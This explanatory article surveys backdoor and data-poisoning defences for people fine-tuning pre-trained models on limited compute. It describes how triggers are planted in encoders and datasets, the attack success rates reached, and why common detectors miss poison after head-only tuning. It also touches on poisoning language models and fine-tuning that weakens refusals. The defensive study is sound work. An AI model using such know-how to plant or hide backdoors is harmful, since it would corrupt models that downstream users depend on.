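# Defending fine-tuned machine-learning models when compute is limited

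## Who fine-tunes pre-trained models, and what can be wrong with them

Fine-tuning means continuing to train all or part of a pre-trained model on new data for a particular job. A pre-trained model is one that its makers trained on a large general dataset and then released for others to adapt. The many people who adapt such a model because they lack the resources to train one from scratch are called downstream users. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them, and traced which had descended from which. Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, heads a family of 147 models spanning five generations. Some of its descendants are fine-tuned versions. Others are only quantized, which means that someone stored the same weights at lower precision to save memory. Later generations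 tend to have less documentation, so a person who uses a fourth-generation copy may know little about who altered it before them.

*Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) shows why people fine-tune existing models. Fergus wanted a classifier for British wildlife cameras that could tell red squirrels from grey ones. DeepFaune, an open French classifier, labels both as "squirrel". SpeciesNet, a global classifier, took more than 65 million images to train. Fergus adapted DeepFaune on 42,719 labelled pictures in 48 minutes, using a single graphics card. On hand-checked images from a separate archive, the adapted model identified the species correctly 88.8% of the time, against 56.5% for the newest DeepFaune and 59.0% for SpeciesNet. Much of that gap comes from differences in the labels the models use. When "squirrel" counted as correct for either species, and other coarse labels were treated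 the same way, the newest DeepFaune reached 91.4%. Fine-tuning still gave Fergus the labels he needed, and a tenth of the training pictures would have done about as well.

### From a downloaded encoder to a working classifier

A simpler case is a small firm that wants to sort photographs into ten categories. It has 50,000 labelled pictures and a modest computer. It downloads an image encoder, the large part of a model that turns a picture into a list of numbers (features) describing it. It then adds a classification head, here three layers that turn the features into one of the ten labels. These numbers match the main test setup in *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which studies users in this firm's position. That setup uses a ResNet-18 encoder, a standard and fairly small image network, and pictures from CIFAR-10, a public collection of 50,000 training images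 and 10,000 test images.

*10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes a common way to pre-train an encoder, called contrastive learning. The trainer makes two altered copies of each unlabelled photograph by randomly cropping and recolouring it. Training then adjusts the encoder's weights so that it gives similar features to copies of the same photograph and dissimilar features to copies of different ones. Because the photographs need no labels, the dataset can be very large. OpenAI trained CLIP, a related model that matches images to text, on 400 million image-caption pairs. Few individuals could pay for training on that scale, so large companies pre-train the models and everyone else downloads them.

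The firm's own part of the training is short. For each labelled picture, the encoder produces features, the head turns them into ten probabilities, and a loss function measures how far those probabilities are from the right answer. The backward pass then computes how each trainable weight should change. The amount of compute this takes depends heavily on which weights the firm allows to change.

Head-only tuning takes the least compute. The encoder is frozen, meaning its weights do not change, so the same picture always yields the same features and the firm can compute them once and store them. In the experiments for *CanViT* (2026), a paper on vision models, the researchers ran frozen encoders over the training images, saved the features to disk, and then trained classifiers on them, which made it practical to try many training settings. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection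 through DINOv3* (2025) reports that a single-layer head on a frozen encoder cut training compute more than 300-fold relative to CNNSpot, an older detector of fake images. The detectors also differ in how much data they train on, so freezing may not account for the whole reduction.

Adapters take more compute to train. An adapter is a small set of added weights that the user trains in place of the model's own. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds to it the product of two much smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$, so the layer computes with $W + BA$. If $W$ is 1,000 by 1,000, $B$ is 1,000 by 8, and $A$ is 8 by 1,000, the user trains 16,000 weights instead of a million. This reduces compute by less than it reduces the number of trained weights, because the backward pass still has to go through the frozen layers to reach the adapters.

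Full fine-tuning continues to train all the weights and uses the most compute of the three. Jia and colleagues describe it as the way to adapt BERT, an early language model. Other approaches fall in between. Fergus, for example, trained a new head for five passes over the data with the encoder frozen, then unfroze the last 4 of the encoder's 24 blocks and continued at a hundredth of the learning rate. Besides saving compute, he wanted to preserve the model's useful general features, which large changes to a big network on a small dataset can erase.

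### Backdoors, and how to measure them

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by an attacker. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists several kinds of trigger, including a small sticker, a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, a slight warp, and an everyday object such as a pair of glasses. The classic attack, BadNets, is crude. The attacker stamps a small square on a few training pictures and changes their labels to a target class. These altered pictures are called poisoned samples. A model trained on them learns to assign pictures with the square to the target class, along with its intended task. A variant called Blended mixes a faint pattern into the picture instead of stamping a patch on it.

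Two numbers describe how well such an attack works. Write $F(x)$ for the label that the finished classifier gives to picture $x$, $y$ for the correct label, $T(x)$ for the same picture with the trigger added, and $t$ for the attacker's target class. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr\,[\,F(x) = y\,]$$

$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr\,[\,F(T(x)) = t \;\mid\; y \neq t\,]$$

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test pictures that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of trigger-carrying pictures from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. Abbasi and colleagues instead define the rate over all test inputs, including those that belong to the target class. Under their definition, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would score 10% on ten equally common classes, because it labels the target-class pictures correctly. Small differences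 between published rates may therefore come entirely from differences in definition.

An attacker wants both the clean accuracy and the attack success rate to be high. In one test, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 1,250 of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, about one in forty, with "bird" as the target. They then froze a clean encoder and trained only the three-layer head, with no defence. Clean accuracy was 85.04% and the attack success rate was 92.21%. At those rates, the model labels about 8,500 of the 10,000 test pictures correctly, but if the trigger is added to the 9,000 that do not show birds, it labels about 8,300 of them "bird". With the Blended attack, the figures were 84.84% and 89.12%. The firm would see only the clean accuracy, because it cannot test for a trigger it does not know. Freezing the clean encoder did not prevent the attack, since the three-layer head was enough to hold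 the backdoor.

### Where the poison can enter

Zhang and colleagues separate three threats by what the attacker has managed to reach.

In encoder poisoning, the firm's own pictures are clean, but the encoder it downloads contains a backdoor. The company that released the encoder may have planted the backdoor, someone else may have uploaded an altered copy of a clean encoder, or an attacker may have slipped poisoned pictures into the company's pre-training data. The attacker aims to make the encoder map any picture with the trigger to features like those of the target class, so that a head later trained on clean data will assign the picture to that class. Jia and colleagues call a flawed encoder a "single point of failure" because every classifier built on it can inherit the flaw.

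Dataset poisoning is the reverse case, as in the bird example. The encoder is clean, but the attacker has placed a limited number of poisoned samples among the firm's 50,000 pictures, perhaps because the firm collected the pictures from the web or bought them. This attacker does not need to know which encoder the firm will use.

Adaptive poisoning, as Zhang and colleagues call it, combines the two by putting the same trigger in both the encoder and the dataset. This could happen if the firm gets its model and data from one dishonest supplier. Cleaning only one may then leave the backdoor working through the other.

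The results without a defence show how much the route affects attack success. Attack success rates are percentages, rounded down. ImageNet-10 is a selection of ten classes from ImageNet, a large public image collection.

| Encoder attack | What the attacker tampers with | Firm's pictures | Poisoned encoder only | Same trigger in encoder and dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | the encoder's weights | CIFAR-10 | 98 | 99 |
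| DRUPE | the encoder's weights | CIFAR-10 | 80 | 99 |
| CTRL | the pre-training pictures | CIFAR-10 | 44 | 53 |
| SSLBackdoor | the pre-training pictures | ImageNet-10 | 36 | 87 |
| CorruptEncoder | the pre-training pictures | ImageNet-10 | 58 | 92 |

An attacker who can edit the weights directly does far better than one who can only contaminate the pre-training data. On two other datasets, CTRL alone had a success rate below 10%. But a weak backdoor in the encoder can become a strong one when the firm's dataset carries the same trigger, as SSLBackdoor shows. Two attackers, unaware of each other, can also poison the encoder and the dataset separately, with different triggers and targets. All of these figures measure what an attack achieves once it is in place, not how often anyone poisons a public encoder in practice.

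A model can also be attacked without a backdoor. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the model gets it wrong. The attacker changes only the input image, not the weights or the training data, so a clean encoder and a clean dataset don't protect the model by themselves.

The other problem concerns language models. Developers usually train a chat model to refuse harmful requests before they release it, but later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals, even when the data is harmless and no attacker is involved.

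### What the firm has to work without

The firm has the encoder's weights and all 50,000 pictures, and it can inspect or change any of them. But according to Zhang and colleagues, it typically lacks four things.

A defender with limited compute lacks the memory to compute gradients for the whole encoder. But most published defences against backdoors assume that the defender can train the entire network, often from scratch.

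The firm fine-tuning a model lacks the pre-training data. Companies increasingly withhold these datasets for commercial or privacy reasons. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, examined Hugging Face's download history and found that models with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. The firm therefore cannot search the data for poison or repeat the pre-training to see whether a clean run behaves differently.

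The team fine-tuning the model has no dataset that it can guarantee to be clean. Even careful, honest teams lose track of where their pictures came from. When Fergus compared his 21,640 evaluation images with his own training archive, which had grown over a decade, he found that 1,039 of them were exact copies of images already in the archive. No one had planted them. Poisoned samples are harder to find, because a file comparison finds only exact copies and a person checking the pictures would have to spot a faint pattern without knowing what it looks like.

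Finally, the firm does not know which threat it faces. The encoder, the dataset, both or neither may be poisoned. A defence built for one of these cases can be useless in another, so the firm has to suspect both the encoder and the dataset. Zhang and colleagues designed their defence for this setting, and it starts from the few samples the firm can trust.

"Limited compute" also covers more than one kind of shortage, so a defence that suits one user may be impractical for another. Zhang and colleagues assume scarce memory but allow the defence to run for a relatively long time. A firm that rents a large graphics card by the hour has the memory but pays for every additional training run. A third constraint is the compute needed for each prediction once the model is in use, which checks on incoming pictures can increase by up to two orders of magnitude.

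The assumption about memory is also somewhat doubtful. Fergus trained part of an encoder much larger than a ResNet-18 in under 4 GB of graphics memory, so a firm with an ordinary workstation could probably fine-tune an entire ResNet-18. The constraint is more plausible for small devices, or for encoders much larger than the one Zhang and colleagues used in most of their tests.

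## Where a defence spends memory and computing time

The memory and computing time a defence needs depend on how much one training step uses and on how many extra steps, networks or passes the defence adds. A step on a language model with 7 billion weights uses far more of both than a step on a ResNet-18, so a defence that is trivial to run on the ResNet-18 can be impractical on the language model.

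### Inside one training step

A step begins with a batch of examples, say 32 pictures. In the forward pass, each layer multiplies its input by its weight matrix and applies a simple nonlinear function, and the result becomes the input to the next layer. The software has to keep many of these intermediate results, called activations, in memory because the backward pass will use them.

The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse. Boughammoura (2026), in *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System*, sets out the standard calculation for each layer. Write $x_{\ell-1}$ for the input to layer $\ell$, $W_\ell$ for its weights, and $\delta_\ell$ for the error signal at that layer, meaning how much the loss would change if the product $W_\ell x_{\ell-1}$ changed slightly. Then

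$$\text{weight gradient: } G_\ell = \delta_\ell\, x_{\ell-1}^{\top} \qquad\qquad \text{signal for the layer below: } e_{\ell-1} = W_\ell^{\top}\delta_\ell$$

The gradient $G_\ell$ shows how each weight in the layer should change. Multiplying $e_{\ell-1}$ by the slope of the nonlinear function gives $\delta_{\ell-1}$, and the calculation repeats one layer down. The forward pass needs one matrix product per layer and the backward pass needs two more of about the same size, so a full training step takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as a prediction.

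Last, the optimiser uses the gradients to update the weights. Adam, a popular optimiser, keeps two running averages for every trainable weight, one of its gradient and one of the squared gradient. These averages, called the optimiser state, stay in memory between steps.

### The memory account for a 7-billion-parameter model

Training for large models usually uses mixed precision, which does most of the arithmetic in 16-bit numbers but uses 32 bits for quantities that accumulate many tiny changes. With the Adam optimiser, this takes 16 bytes per weight, according to both *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large models into memory, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026). The 2026 paper lists 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a 32-bit master copy of the weight and 8 for Adam's two averages. For 7 billion weights, the total is 112 GB, more than the 80 GB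 on an H100, a common data-centre graphics card.

Adapters remove most of this memory use, because frozen weights need no gradient, master copy or averages. The table below gives memory in gigabytes, excluding activations, and assumes 35 million adapter weights, or half a percent of the model.

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, 16-bit frozen weights | LoRA, 4-bit frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 0 | 14 | 3.5 |
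| Trainable weights | 14 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Gradients | 14 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 32-bit master copy | 28 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Adam's averages | 56 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Total | 112 | 14.6 | 4.1 |

Published figures follow this pattern, but not always with the same number of bytes per weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the method, cut training memory for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. The starting figure is only about 7 bytes per weight. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023), which added the 4-bit frozen weights, put full fine-tuning of a 65-billion-weight model at more than 780 GB, or 12 bytes per weight, which would fit a recipe without the master copy. *LoRAFusion* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave 1,120 GB for full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-weight model, exactly 16 bytes per weight, and 142 GB with LoRA. Its formula allows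 32 bytes per adapter weight instead of 16, which would add about half a gigabyte in the example above.

The 3.5 GB for 4-bit weights is a minimum. Dettmers and colleagues measured 5,048 MB for a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model. Quantization stores a scaling constant for each small block of weights, but in their method these take only about 0.1 GB, so most of the difference probably comes from parts of the model kept at higher precision. The software converts the 4-bit weights back to 16 bits for each calculation, so quantization saves memory without reducing the arithmetic.

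Activations can take more memory than everything else in a LoRA run. With one sequence per batch, Dettmers and colleagues found that the adapters took 26 MB, while the gradients with respect to the adapters' inputs took 567 MB. In *Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Low-Rank Activation Compression*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran LoRA on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA 2. Gradients and optimiser state stayed under 1 GB, but activation memory grew in proportion to the batch size and the length of the text, and reached 64 GB in the largest settings. The largest figures are estimates, because those runs would not fit on the consumer cards they used. Larger batches and longer text could therefore raise the 14.6 GB in the table to nearly 80 GB, even with the same number of trainable weights.

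In smaller models, activations take an even larger share of memory. *FedQuad* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large, a language encoder with 355 million weights, needed around 25 GB, and that LoRA with a batch of 32 still needed 17.4 GB. The paper puts the activations at 15.9 GB in one place and 11.5 GB in another. The higher figure fits better, since the weights take only about 1.4 GB at 32 bits. The small firm's ResNet-18 has roughly 11 million weights, so its weights, gradients and optimiser state need less than 0.2 GB even under full fine-tuning. If that firm runs out of memory, the activations are almost certainly the reason, and a smaller batch may be enough to fix it.

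Another remedy is gradient checkpointing, which keeps only some of the activations and recomputes the others during the backward pass. It reduced the 567 MB that Dettmers and colleagues measured to an average of 18 MB per sequence. Recomputing adds up to one forward pass per step, or about a third more arithmetic. This suits the users Zhang and colleagues had in mind, who have little memory but can wait. Shi and colleagues instead compress the stored activations, which cut activation memory by about 80% compared with ordinary LoRA, with similar accuracy.

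A defence that keeps another model loaded needs more memory. For comparison, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, reports that ordinary full fine-tuning of a 1.7-billion-weight model can need around 50 GB. At 16 bytes per weight, the model accounts for only 27 GB of that. Activations and a separate engine that generates text during training make up the rest.

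### Why a few trainable weights can still be expensive

In head-only tuning, the backward pass stops at the encoder, because the encoder's weights don't need updating and the head's gradients depend on the error signals inside the head and the features that enter it. Boughammoura proves that in a plain layered network with the first $k$ of $L$ layers frozen, the backward pass takes $2(L-k)$ operations instead of $2L$. Training also doesn't need to store the encoder's activations.

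Storing the features also avoids repeating the encoder's forward pass, and it takes little space. A ResNet-18 produces 512 features per picture, so the features for all 50,000 pictures take up about 100 MB at 32 bits each. But they stay valid only while the encoder and the pictures are fixed. If training randomly crops or recolours the pictures each time, the features change and the forward pass has to run again.

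Training weights near the input loses most of these savings. However few weights are trained, the backward pass has to run from the output to the earliest of them, through any frozen layers in between, and the activations along the way have to stay in memory.

Li and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base, which has 12 layers, with adapters in only four layers at a time. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

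| Layers with adapters | Memory, relative to adapting all 12 | Time per step, relative to the last four | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four | 93% | 1.87 | 64.1% |
| Middle four | 69.9% | about 1.36 | 77.7% |
| Last four | 46.5% | 1 | 73.4% |

All three versions trained the same number of layers, but the first used twice as much memory as the last and was the least accurate. Each additional layer of adapters, counting back from the output, added about 5 milliseconds and 199 MB. Extending the adapters from the last eight layers to all twelve raised accuracy by only 0.4%. Someone who cares only about clean accuracy therefore has a good reason not to add adapters to the early layers, even if those layers contain a backdoor.

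LoRA saves little time because it avoids only one of the three matrix products. For a frozen weight matrix, the software can skip the gradient $G_\ell$, but it still has to compute the forward product and the signal for the layer below, so the saving is at most about a third. On RoBERTa-large, Li and colleagues measured a fall from 1,002 to 699 milliseconds per batch, or 30.2%. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues raised throughput from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second on each card, which shortens training by about a quarter. The adapters also add delay. Zhu and colleagues found that a layer with an adapter ran about 40% slower in the forward pass than the same frozen layer without one, mostly because the adapter's small calculations repeatedly read and write large activations.

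Some defences need a full backward pass even though they change no weights. Suppose the firm searches for a hidden trigger by adjusting a pattern and a mask, which controls where the pattern appears, until the classifier's output changes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels, so the pattern has 3,072 colour values and the mask has 1,024. The search optimises only about 4,000 numbers, compared with 11 million weights in the encoder. But those numbers are at the input, so every adjustment requires an error signal from the output back to the pixels. Generating an adversarial example also requires this full pass.

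One way to save memory is to train a small side network that reads the frozen model's intermediate features, as in *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (2025), so that the backward pass stays within the side network. The drawback for defence is that the frozen features do not change. If the main model already maps pictures with a trigger to the wrong features, the side network has to learn to discount those features using whatever clean data the user has.

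### What each kind of defence multiplies

The next table compares common kinds of defence with one ordinary training run or prediction. $C$ is the number of classes, $N$ the number of auxiliary models or data partitions, $S$ the number of steps used to generate each adversarial example, and $q$ the number of altered copies of an input that a filter checks. The multipliers follow from the account above, and actual running times will vary.

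| Kind of defence | What it multiplies | What usually runs out first |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | Replaces a short fine-tuning run with all of pre-training | Time, and access to the pre-training data |
| Training a second full network | About 2 × training time, or 2 × memory if both train at once | Memory for a large model, time for a small one |
| Training auxiliary models for a detector | $N$ additional training runs | Time, then clean data |
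| Training one model per data partition | About 1 × total training, but $N$ × each prediction | Time per prediction, and examples per model |
| Searching for a trigger class by class | $C$ searches, each with many full backward passes | Time when there are many classes; also needs the weights |
| Adversarial training | About $(S+1)$ × each full training step | Time |
| Repeated passes per query | About $(q+1)$ × each prediction | Time per prediction |

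Retraining is the clearest case of a defence that needs more computing time than a downstream user has. According to Zhu and colleagues, training a large language model from scratch takes millions of GPU hours. Even a user with that much computing time would often lack the pre-training data.

A second network is less demanding, but its peak memory depends on whether both networks train at the same time. For the 7-billion-weight model, fully training both at once would take 224 GB, not counting activations. Training them one after the other keeps the peak at 112 GB but doubles the time. If the second network is only a frozen reference that the user already has, it adds 14 GB and needs no training run. The multiplier is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which networks are trained and which only make predictions.

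Detectors that learn from auxiliary models need a lot of compute because the defender has to produce many clean and deliberately backdoored models as examples, then train the detector to tell them apart. Using small heads instead of full networks would make each example take little compute, but the detector might then learn only about backdoors that fit in a head and miss one in the encoder.

The computing time needed for a trigger search depends on the task. The firm has ten classes and so needs ten searches, which is manageable. A 1,000-class image model would need 1,000. A language model may choose among about 50,000 tokens at each position, and an attacker's target may be a whole sentence, so testing every possible target separately is hardly realistic. The search also requires gradients, so someone who can only send queries to a hosted model cannot run it, whatever their hardware. They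 can still compare the model's answers to several altered copies of an input.

### Partitioning the data and taking a vote

Training one model per data partition can provide a certified defence, which comes with a proof that a limited number of poisoned samples cannot change a prediction. The other defences in the table do not normally provide such a proof. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) introduced the standard version. A fixed rule, called a hash function, assigns each training sample to one of $N$ partitions based on the sample's contents. The defender trains a separate model on each partition, and the final answer is the class that most of the models predict.

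Because the partitions do not overlap, adding or removing one sample can affect only one model. The proof assumes the worst, that a single poisoned sample gives the attacker complete control of that model's vote. Moving one vote from the leading class to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are their vote counts, the prediction cannot change under any $r$ additions or removals as long as

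$$V_1 - V_2 \geq 2r + 1$$

Suppose 50 models classify a picture, with 35 votes for "bird" and 10 for the runner-up, "plane". The gap is 25, so the guarantee holds for $r = 12$. If the attacker switched 12 votes from "bird" to "plane", "bird" would still win 23 to 22. For a picture that carries a trigger, the guarantee means that the answer is the same as it would have been without the attacker's samples.

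Each of the $N$ models trains on only $1/N$ of the data, so partitioning does not multiply the total training work by $N$. The extra computation comes at prediction time, when every model has to run. Storing 50 fully fine-tuned copies of the 7-billion-weight model would take 700 GB at 16 bits, while 50 sets of adapters would take 3.5 GB on top of one shared copy. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by splitting the data into smaller partitions and placing each one in $d$ different training sets. This requires $Nd$ models instead of $N$, so training and prediction each take about $d$ times as much computation.

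Accuracy is the harder constraint. Each model is weak because it learns from a small part of the data, and weak models disagree, which narrows the voting gap. On CIFAR-10, *Deep Partition Aggregation* could certify at least half of the test pictures against no more than nine insertions or deletions of training pictures. The attack described earlier used 1,250 poisoned pictures. To rule out an attack of that size, the firm would need a gap of 2,501 votes, which requires at least 2,501 models that all agree, each trained on about 20 pictures.

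Frozen features make it practical to train that many models. The firm could run its downloaded encoder once per picture and train 2,501 small heads on the stored features. With a single layer and ten classes, each head has 5,130 weights, so together they have about 13 million, roughly as many as the encoder. Each prediction would need one encoder pass and a little arithmetic. The voting guarantee still holds because the encoder does not depend on the firm's dataset. However, 2,501 heads, each trained on two pictures per class, would still be unlikely to agree unanimously.

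*Deep Partition Aggregation* contained an early form of this idea. In a variant for attacks that change only labels, all the models share features learned from the whole training set without its labels. It certified at least half of the CIFAR-10 test pictures against more than 300 changed labels. That isn't directly comparable with the nine insertions or deletions, because the variant assumes a weaker attacker, who can change labels but can't tamper with the pictures.

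In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of models by dropping the assumption that one changed label is enough to capture a model's vote. They calculate how many labels an attacker would have to change in each partition to switch that partition's model to each of the other classes, then find the combination that overturns the majority with the fewest changes. Suppose ten models split 8 to 1, with one vote for a third class. The voting formula certifies three changed labels, since capturing four models would reverse the result. If each model takes at least 50 changed labels to capture, the attacker must change at least 200, and the guarantee rises to 199.

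In CIFAR-10 tests, 10 partitions analysed this way withstood up to 26.5% more changed labels than 1,000 partitions did, taking the median over test pictures. This is a large saving, but most of it depends on an idealisation, networks of infinite width, for which the calculation is exact. Ordinary networks were also tested, with a looser bound on the effect of poison. The guarantee covers only changed labels, so it does not apply to an attacker who stamps a trigger on the pictures.

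A user with only a few labelled examples per class can also compare features directly instead of using separate models. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) combines a pre-trained model's features for the examples with its features for text. On CIFAR-FS, a version of CIFAR for learning from few examples, the method's certified accuracy was 96% with three poisoned samples, higher than *Deep Partition Aggregation* achieved. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the answer is correct and provably unchanged by the poisoning. The text features help because poisoned pictures in the user's dataset cannot alter them.

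For language models, the computing needed for prediction is still a serious obstacle. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, take a vote on each token, and a change to one token can affect all the later ones. They therefore certify both stability, which means that no token in the answer changes, and validity, which means that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output, even if harmless wording changes. They certified the validity of an agent's tool calls against changes to up to 0.5% of the training data. In preference training, where a model learns from comparisons between answers, they could guarantee stability for eight tokens.

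In Ghitu and Wicker's tests, voting also cut the success rates of actual backdoor attacks from between 40% and 48% to below 6%. To reduce the delay, they tried fine-tuning only part of each model, which made predictions substantially faster but weakened the guarantees. Sharing frozen layers does not by itself invalidate the proof, so the weaker guarantees presumably result from how the partly tuned models vote.

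All versions that use frozen features depend on a clean encoder. In the earlier tests, the BadEncoder attack succeeded 98% of the time even though the firm's own pictures were clean. If the firm trained 50 heads on the corrupted encoder, each would receive the same corrupted features, and most would probably vote for the attacker's class. The voting gap would then be wide and the certificate strong, because changing a few of the firm's pictures would not alter the answer.

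## Why defences designed for full training fail when only the last layers are trained

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of data poisoning, categorises more than 70 defences in computer vision alone. It treats training from scratch separately from fine-tuning, and uses the latter term for head-only tuning. A downstream user may lack the compute for a defence built for full training, or may cut it down to fit and find that it no longer catches anything. Zhang and colleagues mostly tested cut-down versions, made by adapting the public code of existing defences to head-only tuning.

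The detection tests use the ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 setup described earlier, with an encoder pre-trained on 100,000 unlabelled pictures from STL-10. Most of the other tests use an encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and a head that classifies GTSRB, a set of 39,209 German traffic-sign pictures in 43 classes. Poisoned samples make up 20% of the target class, so the 1,250 false "birds" from the earlier example sit among 5,000 real ones. The baseline is the 92.21% success rate that BadNets reached in that example without a defence.

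### Looking for poison in the features

Detection means finding the poisoned pictures, deleting them and training on the rest. Many detectors rely on latent separation, the tendency of poisoned pictures to form a separate group in a trained network's features. The defender trains on the suspect data, takes the features from the last layer before the output, and examines one class at a time. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups and treats the smaller one as suspect. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which a class's features vary most and flags the pictures that lie furthest along it.

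Zhang and colleagues plotted these features after both kinds of training. The boundary between poisoned and clean pictures was clear after full fine-tuning, but blurred or absent after head-only tuning. Activation clustering still found 71.92% of the BadNets poison, but it missed about 350 poisoned pictures and discarded some 2,700 clean ones. When the researchers retrained the head on the remaining pictures, the attack still succeeded 76.02% of the time. Activation clustering found none of the Blended poison.

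The share of poison found is a poor guide to how safe the retrained model will be. Spectral signatures found only 49.76% of the BadNets poison, less than activation clustering did, yet it brought the attack success rate down further, to 59.24%. It also discarded 37.19% of the clean pictures, and clean accuracy fell from 85.04% to 78.33%. It isn't clear why the attack was weaker when more poison was left in, but which pictures remain after filtering probably matters as well as how many.

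### What a linear map can and cannot do

Zhang and colleagues explain the blurring by pointing out that the features these detectors examine are only a linear transformation of the frozen encoder's output. A short calculation shows what follows from that. Take all the pictures labelled "bird". Let $d$ be the difference between the average encoder features of the poisoned ones and those of the real birds, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the real birds' features, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Along a direction $v$, the gap between the two groups, measured against the ordinary variation among birds, is

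$$s(v) = \frac{|v^{\top} d|}{\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma\, v}}$$

Now pass everything through a linear layer with weight matrix $A$. The gap becomes $Ad$ and the covariance becomes $A\Sigma A^{\top}$, so a detector looking along a direction $u$ in the new features sees

$$\frac{|u^{\top} A d|}{\sqrt{u^{\top} A \Sigma A^{\top} u}} = s(A^{\top}u)$$

That is the separation already present along $A^{\top}u$ in the encoder's features. If the trigger shifts a picture's features by half a standard deviation in some direction, doubling the scale along that direction doubles both the shift and the spread, so the ratio stays at one half. Training the head can't produce a wider separation than the frozen features contain. Full fine-tuning can, because it changes the features and can build one that responds strongly to the trigger.

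This doesn't mean that the frozen features contain no trace of the trigger. The head learned the backdoor from them, so they must distinguish a dog with the square from a dog without it. But the detectors don't know which direction to look in. They rely on the direction where a class varies most, or on two obvious clusters, and in frozen features the ordinary differences between one bird and another can easily be larger than the trigger's effect. Training the head does little to change this, since it rewards giving the label "bird" to real birds and poisoned pictures alike. (The linear argument is exact only if the head has no nonlinear functions between its layers. With them, the head could bend the features somewhat, but it would still have to work with what the encoder supplies.)

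### Confusion training

Confusion training is a detector that doesn't depend on clusters. The defender needs a small set of pictures known to be clean, gives them random labels, and trains on them together with the suspect data. With $(X, Y)$ a batch of suspect pictures and their labels, and $(X', Y^*)$ a batch of clean pictures with random labels, the loss is

$$\lambda\,\ell(h(X), Y) + (1-\lambda)\,\ell(h(X'), Y^{*})$$

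where $h$ is the whole classifier, $\ell$ is the usual prediction loss and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The random labels disrupt what the network has learned about ordinary content, such as the link between wings and "bird". They do not disrupt the link between the trigger and "bird", because no clean picture carries the trigger. The pictures that the network still labels as the dataset does should therefore be the poisoned ones.

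With 1,000 clean pictures, confusion training found 0% of the poison in both attacks, and the retrained model was identical to the undefended one. Zhang and colleagues looked at the 40% of training pictures with the lowest loss, where the poison should collect. After full fine-tuning, the poisoned pictures stood out in that group, but after head-only tuning, the group also contained many clean ones. The head has too little freedom to unlearn the ordinary classes while keeping the trigger. An empty result is worse for a user than a noisy one, because a clean dataset would give the same result.

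### An independent test of the detectors

*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) also supports the detection results. It had already tested the same detectors on CIFAR-10, both on networks trained from scratch and on pre-trained networks. The pre-trained networks used a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, with a single layer as the head. The next table gives the percentage of Blended poison each detector found. The figures for training from scratch are calculated from the number of poisoned pictures each detector missed.

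| Detector | From scratch, 20% of data poisoned (Pan and colleagues) | Last layer only, 20% of data poisoned (Pan and colleagues) | Three-layer head, 2.5% of data poisoned (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 96.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Confusion training | 63.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Spectral signatures | 97.7 | 11.6 | 64.5 |
| SPECTRE | 99.7 | 68.5 | 29.4 |
| STRIP | 83.3 | 67.1 | 6.0 |
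| ASSET | 99.9 | 99.2 | 22.9 |

SPECTRE refines spectral signatures, and STRIP alters each picture to check whether its predicted label changes. The two papers report similar results for activation clustering and confusion training but different results for almost every other defence. Spectral signatures did better in one paper and SPECTRE in the other, so neither ranking should guide a choice between them.

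Confusion training can also work with a frozen encoder. Pan and colleagues tested it on the hidden trigger attack, which was designed for transfer learning, and it found 82.4% of the poisoned pictures. Deleting those pictures cut the attack success rate from 56.4% to 8.6%. In this attack the poisoned pictures look correctly labelled, but the attacker has adjusted them so that their features resemble those of trigger-carrying pictures from another class, which probably makes them stand out in the frozen encoder's features. Pan and colleagues also found that confusion training depends heavily on how the defender balances the two losses, so better settings might have improved some of the zero results.

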